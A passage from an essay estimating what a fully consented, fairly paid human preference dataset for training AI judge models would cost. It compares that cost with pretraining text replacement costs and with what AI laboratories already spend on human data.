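Human judges needn't label everything. If a model with 125 million weights can learn to judge from 34,000 human labels, TinyComma or Comma could probably do the same with labels from consenting, well-paid annotators. Such a judge would be trained without unlicensed text or labels from unknown annotators. Afzali and colleagues started from models trained on ordinary web text, so a developer would first have to test whether an openly licensed judge is as accurate. The developer could do this cheaply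 by withholding a few thousand of the human labels from training and counting how many the judge predicts correctly.

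## What a fully consented dataset would cost

Labelling a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $1.1 million if annotators earned $20 an hour. Paid training, commissioned prompts, consent, red-teaming and audits would bring the total to about $2.6 million. Both figures depend on assumptions, because Nvidia hasn't published its annotators' pay or hours.

### The formula

The cost of the judgments is

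cost = samples × judgments per sample × hours per judgment × hourly pay × (1 + overhead) + allowance for rejected work

| Term | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | comparisons in the finished dataset | 40,476 | published |
| Judgments per sample | people who judge each comparison | 4 | assumption; Nvidia used 3–5 |
| Hours per judgment | time to read, decide and explain | 0.25 | assumption |
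| Hourly pay | what an annotator receives for an hour of judging | $20 or $60 | assumption |
| Overhead | recruitment, management, checking, payroll charges and any vendor's profit, as a share of pay | 40% | assumption |
| Allowance for rejected work | the cost of judgments that the buyer pays for but doesn't use | one comparison in five | assumption |

Four judgments of 15 minutes each take one hour per comparison, so the dataset takes 40,476 hours. At $20 an hour, the annotators earn about $810,000, and overhead raises the total to $1.13 million. At $60 an hour, the total with overhead is $3.4 million.

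The hourly rate has to be higher on a crowd platform because people there also spend unpaid time looking for tasks. With the 30 per cent allowance proposed earlier, a buyer who wants annotators to earn an effective $20 an hour has to pay $26.

The 40,476 comparisons are the ones Nvidia kept after filtering. A buyer who discards one comparison in five has to commission 50,595 to keep that many, which adds $283,000 at the lower rate and $850,000 at the higher one. If the buyer discards half, the total cost doubles. One in five may be optimistic, because buyers throw out a lot of early data while they are still revising the instructions.

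Mercor's accounts suggest that 40 per cent is a reasonable overhead when buying from a vendor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on a report in The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million and says that about two-thirds of it goes to contractors. Mercor's customers therefore pay roughly $1.50 for each dollar a contractor earns, an overhead of 50 per cent.

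That overhead could grow. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 per cent last year to 33 per cent in the second quarter, and the company forecasts 56 per cent by 2030. If contractors' pay makes up nearly all of the direct costs, a 56 per cent margin means an overhead of about 127 per cent. With annotators still earning $20 an hour, labelling the same dataset would then cost $1.84 million.

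Long chains of subcontractors can take even more. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* ("The hidden world of large-model data", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through several companies until the price per item was only 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 22 to 44 US cents. The first 5 per cent of the data was carefully labelled, and the other 95 per cent was padding. A large data budget therefore doesn't guarantee decent pay or good labels.

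### Is 15 minutes realistic?

Text length gives a rough check on the time per judgment. According to Wang and colleagues, the average comparison has 2,638 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of 1,695 characters each, which total about 1,000 English words. An adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute needs a little over four minutes to read that much.

Writing takes longer than reading. In its full guidelines, Nvidia asked annotators to write 50 to 250 words about each of two answers and another 10 to 50 about the choice between them. The midpoints of those ranges add up to 330 words, which take 11 minutes to type at 30 words a minute. Reading and typing then fill the 15 minutes, leaving no time to think or look up a fact. Together they would take about eight minutes at the minimum length and more than 22 at the maximum.

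If a buyer wanted only the choice and a one-sentence reason, five minutes would probably be enough for simple material. That would cut the labelling bill from $1.13 million to $378,000. But the buyer would lose the longer explanations, which help the buyer spot annotators who clicked without reading.

At 15 minutes and $20 an hour, each judgment costs $7 including overhead. Lambert gives $1 as a typical price, which buys about two minutes of work at these rates. A buyer who pays that little is getting judgments that are either very quick or badly paid.

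The formula also gives a plausible result for Llama 2. If one person had judged each of Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons at the same pay rate and speed, the work would have cost $9.9 million, just below the guess in Interconnects of $10–20 million or more.

### Expertise and scale

The next table gives the cost of labelling the dataset, in millions of dollars, without adding anything for rejected work. PYMNTS found the two highest rates in advertisements for physicists and civil rights lawyers.

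| Time per judgment | $20 an hour | $60 an hour | $170 an hour | $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.38 | 1.13 | 3.21 | 7.56 |
| 15 minutes | 1.13 | 3.40 | 9.63 | 22.67 |
| 30 minutes | 2.27 | 6.80 | 19.27 | 45.33 |

Buyers don't need to pay a lawyer $400 an hour for general comparisons, such as those between two answers about sleep. HelpSteer3-Preference has 18,638 general comparisons, 8,063 in languages other than English, 8,857 about code and 4,918 about science. Suppose annotators earn $20 an hour for general comparisons, $30 for those in other languages, $80 for code and $100 for science. The annotation would cost $2.54 million, an average of about $45 an hour, before overhead. Code and science would account for a third of the comparisons and two-thirds of the pay.

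A million comparisons would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 560 full-time annotators. They would cost $28 million at $20 an hour, $63 million with the mixture of rates and $84 million at $60 an hour. Buying in bulk would save little, because most of the cost is people's time.

Some newer kinds of data cost far more per item. 凤凰网 reports that on Katya's first project for Mercor, writing one question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria took several hours. At the $45 an hour advertised for her line of work, three hours would cost $189 with overhead, nearly seven times the $28 for a comparison that four people judge at $20 an hour.

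Records of people using software can sell for even more. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("The fierce rise of AI data companies", 2026) gives asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,480) for a complete workplace task. These prices make consent harder to protect. The article describes the founder of a profitable app who was tempted to sell usage data after hearing what DeepSeek and other model companies would pay. The app's users did the recorded work, but such a sale would not require the founder to pay them or ask their permission.

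### What consent, care and audits add

A complete budget needs several more line items. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars and include the same 40 per cent overhead on pay.

| Item | At $20 an hour | At $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments in the finished dataset | 1,133 | 3,400 |
| Rejected judgments | 283 | 850 |
| Paid training | 358 | 1,075 |
| Commissioned prompts | 354 | 1,062 |
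| Consent administration | 190 | 369 |
| Red-teaming, with care for the people who do it | 169 | 320 |
| Audits | 130 | 149 |
| Total | about 2,620 | about 7,230 |

All the added lines are estimates. Training takes two hours for each of 6,400 annotators, the number Nvidia's vendors used. Each of the 50,595 prompts takes 15 minutes: ten for a contributor to write it and five for a second person to check that nobody could recognise a private individual in it. Long conversations would take more time.

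Each annotator gets half an hour's pay to read the consent notice and ask questions. Another $100,000 pays for legal review and someone to answer queries and process withdrawals. The audits cost $30,000 a quarter for a year. Every quarter the auditor also questions 240 annotators and pays each directly for half an hour, so this pay carries no overhead.

Nvidia filtered out unsafe prompts, so red-teaming data has to come from a separate collection. The budget allows for 20,000 conversations, which would take 2,000 hours at the pace of Anthropic's 2022 study, about ten an hour. A ten-minute break in each hour and a 15-minute debriefing after each two-hour session raise the total to 2,700 paid hours. Red-teamers also receive an extra $10 for each hour of their sessions, and each of the 40 people involved can have ten counselling sessions at $150 each.

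These protections triple the cost of a red-teaming conversation, from $2.80 to $8.46. But they add only $113,000 to the $20-an-hour budget, because the budget covers far fewer hours of disturbing work than of ordinary judging. Counselling is therefore unlikely to make the dataset unaffordable.

Training 6,400 annotators and paying them to read the consent notice is a bigger expense, costing $448,000 at the lower rate. With 640 annotators, this would cost $45,000, and the total would fall to about $2.2 million. Each person would then judge for about 79 hours instead of eight, and the dataset would reflect fewer people's opinions.

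Suppose a less scrupulous buyer pays $15 an hour, takes free prompts from the web, and pays nothing for training, rejected work, consent, counselling or audits. The same quantity of data would cost this buyer about $890,000. Doing the work properly at $20 an hour costs almost three times as much, or $1.7 million more.

### Who could afford it

For a leading laboratory, $1.7 million is trivial. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2.62 million in roughly 20 minutes and $7.23 million in under an hour. If every line of the more expensive budget grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, a million comparisons would cost $179 million, about one day's revenue.

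Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the same quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. An extra $179 million would have increased that loss by almost a third. But the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay for a million fully consented comparisons without endangering the business.

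Few university groups could spend $2.6 million on one dataset. PRISM shows what they can do with much less. Kirk and colleagues estimated the cost of paying its 1,500 participants at £14,850. A group could also collect 9,125 comparisons, the size of Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference. A reward model trained on that dataset did almost as well on RM-Bench as one trained on the whole of its successor. At $20 an hour, four 15-minute judgments of each comparison would cost $256,000, and three five-minute judgments would cost $64,000. Prompts, training and consent would be extra.

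Training can cost small developers so little that data could be their main expense. The developers of SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries, spent $360 on computing to train it. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the model's 600 annotated examples cost about $60,000 to produce, or 167 times as much. They assume a rough price of $100 per example, but even at $10 the data would have cost 17 times as much as the computing.

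A developer in that position has a strong financial reason to use free prompts and AI feedback. Combining human and AI labelling with 7 per cent of the human work, as Xu and colleagues do, would cut the cost of judgments from $1.13 million to about $79,000. That would make fair pay affordable, but it would leave open whether people had consented to the use of their data to train the judge model.

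### Why pretraining text is different

Kandpal and Raffel applied similar arithmetic to pretraining. They asked what it would cost to hire people to write a new body of text as long as the one a model was trained on, which economists call its replacement cost:

cost = words ÷ (30 words a minute × 60) × $3.85

The hourly rate is the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. At that rate, each word costs about a fifth of a cent, and a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the cost of training each of 64 models, counting hardware, energy and sometimes staff, and found that the text was 10 to 1,000 times as expensive.

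Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words at a typical three-quarters of a word per token. Writing them at 1,800 words an hour would take 833 million hours and cost $3.2 billion, which is just under $4 an hour. At $20 an hour with 40 per cent overhead, it would cost $23 billion. Judging every comparison in HelpSteer3-Preference four times takes about one twenty-thousandth as many hours.

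Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures so that nobody could accuse them of exaggerating. Thirty words a minute is a modest typing speed, but it leaves no time to research, think or revise. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, about 400 times as much.

The ratio of text cost to training cost is less reliable than the text cost alone, because it also depends on how cheaply a company trains. For DeepSeek-V3, the text cost 6,000 times as much as the training, well outside the paper's headline range. A company that finds a cheaper way to train raises the ratio even if it uses no more of other people's work.

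Replacement cost also differs from what a company would have to pay for permission. The text already exists, and often someone has already paid for it, as a newspaper pays its reporters. An author can license the same article to several companies and might accept far less than the cost of writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is therefore a good measure of how much labour a model relies on but a poor predictor of licence fees.

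Another objection to paying contributors is that a model learns from text much as people do. A programmer who reads a blog post about the Rust programming language, uses it to speed up the company's software and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but one better-informed programmer probably does the blogger little harm, while a model can give the same information to millions of people who might otherwise have visited the blog.

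Even a company that wanted to pay might not be able to. At these low rates, the text would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, including three for which it would have cost more than their entire annual revenue. Only the richest companies could afford to pay up front, which could entrench their lead. Companies would also struggle to find the people they owed, since most web pages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them.

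Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties instead. If Anthropic shared 1 per cent of its third-quarter revenue equally among 100 million authors, each would get $1.70 for the quarter, and transfer fees could take much of that. The company could afford this, but most authors would gain little unless the share was much larger or went mainly to those whose text contributed most to the model. Nobody can yet measure that contribution accurately for a large model.

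Using less text would save more. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times caused little loss of quality. On that basis, half a trillion tokens could replace Llama 2's two trillion, and paying people $3.85 an hour to write them would cost $800 million. That is still about 300 times the $2.62 million budget for a consented preference dataset, so openly licensed text remains the more practical choice for pretraining.

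### What companies already spend

Laboratories don't publish their spending on human data, so estimates mostly come from vendors' sales. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, gives the largest available figure for current spending, roughly $7 billion a year across all vendors, excluding work that laboratories do themselves. Mercor would account for a large part of it. The company says it has reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. But the $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, and Mercor took in $614 million in the first six months.

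Chinese laboratories seem to spend less. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, citing Forbes, says the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, an average of $83 million each. Huxiu's article on the hidden data market puts China's budget for its most advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or $300 million. The two figures may cover different things, since the $500 million includes ordinary labelling.

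Zhu and Kang argue that human data already costs more than computing. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Labelbox and other labelling companies. The total was about 3.1 times the reported computing costs of training six leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

Zhu and Kang counted only the computing for each model's final training run, which they note excludes building data centres and the research beforehand. If the experiments before each final run cost a little over twice as much as the run itself, total computing costs would equal the labelling costs. The labelling total also includes the vendors' profits and probably sales to customers who had nothing to do with these six models. Human data is therefore a serious expense, but it may not be the largest one.

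Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth is much weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, accounts for most of the labelling increase. The market as a whole can't have grown that fast. Scale and Surge alone reportedly earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 leaves $24 million for 2023, barely more than Interconnects guessed that Meta spent on preference data for a single model.

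Industry observers disagree about how much this spending matters. willdepue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, because they are running out of useful public text and will need experts to record knowledge that was never online. On this view, OpenAI leads in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity largely because each collected data intensively for its subject. willdepue assumes that spending on data will rise along with spending on computing, and includes licences for private archives as well as annotators' work in the forecast.

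By one sceptical estimate, AI progress would slow by less than 25 per cent if each company froze its spending on expert-made data at about $100 million a year. The reasons given are that companies spend far more on researchers and experiments, that models increasingly help produce training data, and that most labelling needs good judgment rather than rare expertise. Models have also improved greatly in mathematics and cybersecurity, although Anthropic, for one, doesn't appear to have hired large numbers of specialists in either field to label data.

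The two sides explain the same progress in opposite ways, and outsiders can't tell which is right while laboratories keep their data budgets private. The sceptical estimate of 25 per cent is a personal judgment that no experiment supports. But willdepue's examples don't prove much either, because a laboratory that concentrates on mathematics will probably give it more researchers and computing as well as more data.

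A large laboratory can afford fair pay on either view. If expert data drives progress, companies have good reason to pay for it, and better pay would help them keep good annotators. If expert data matters less, they can buy fewer judgments and pay more for each. Even the sceptic's $100 million a year would cover about 560,000 comparisons at $60 an hour, along with paid training, commissioned prompts, counselling and audits. Nvidia released about one-fourteenth as many comparisons.
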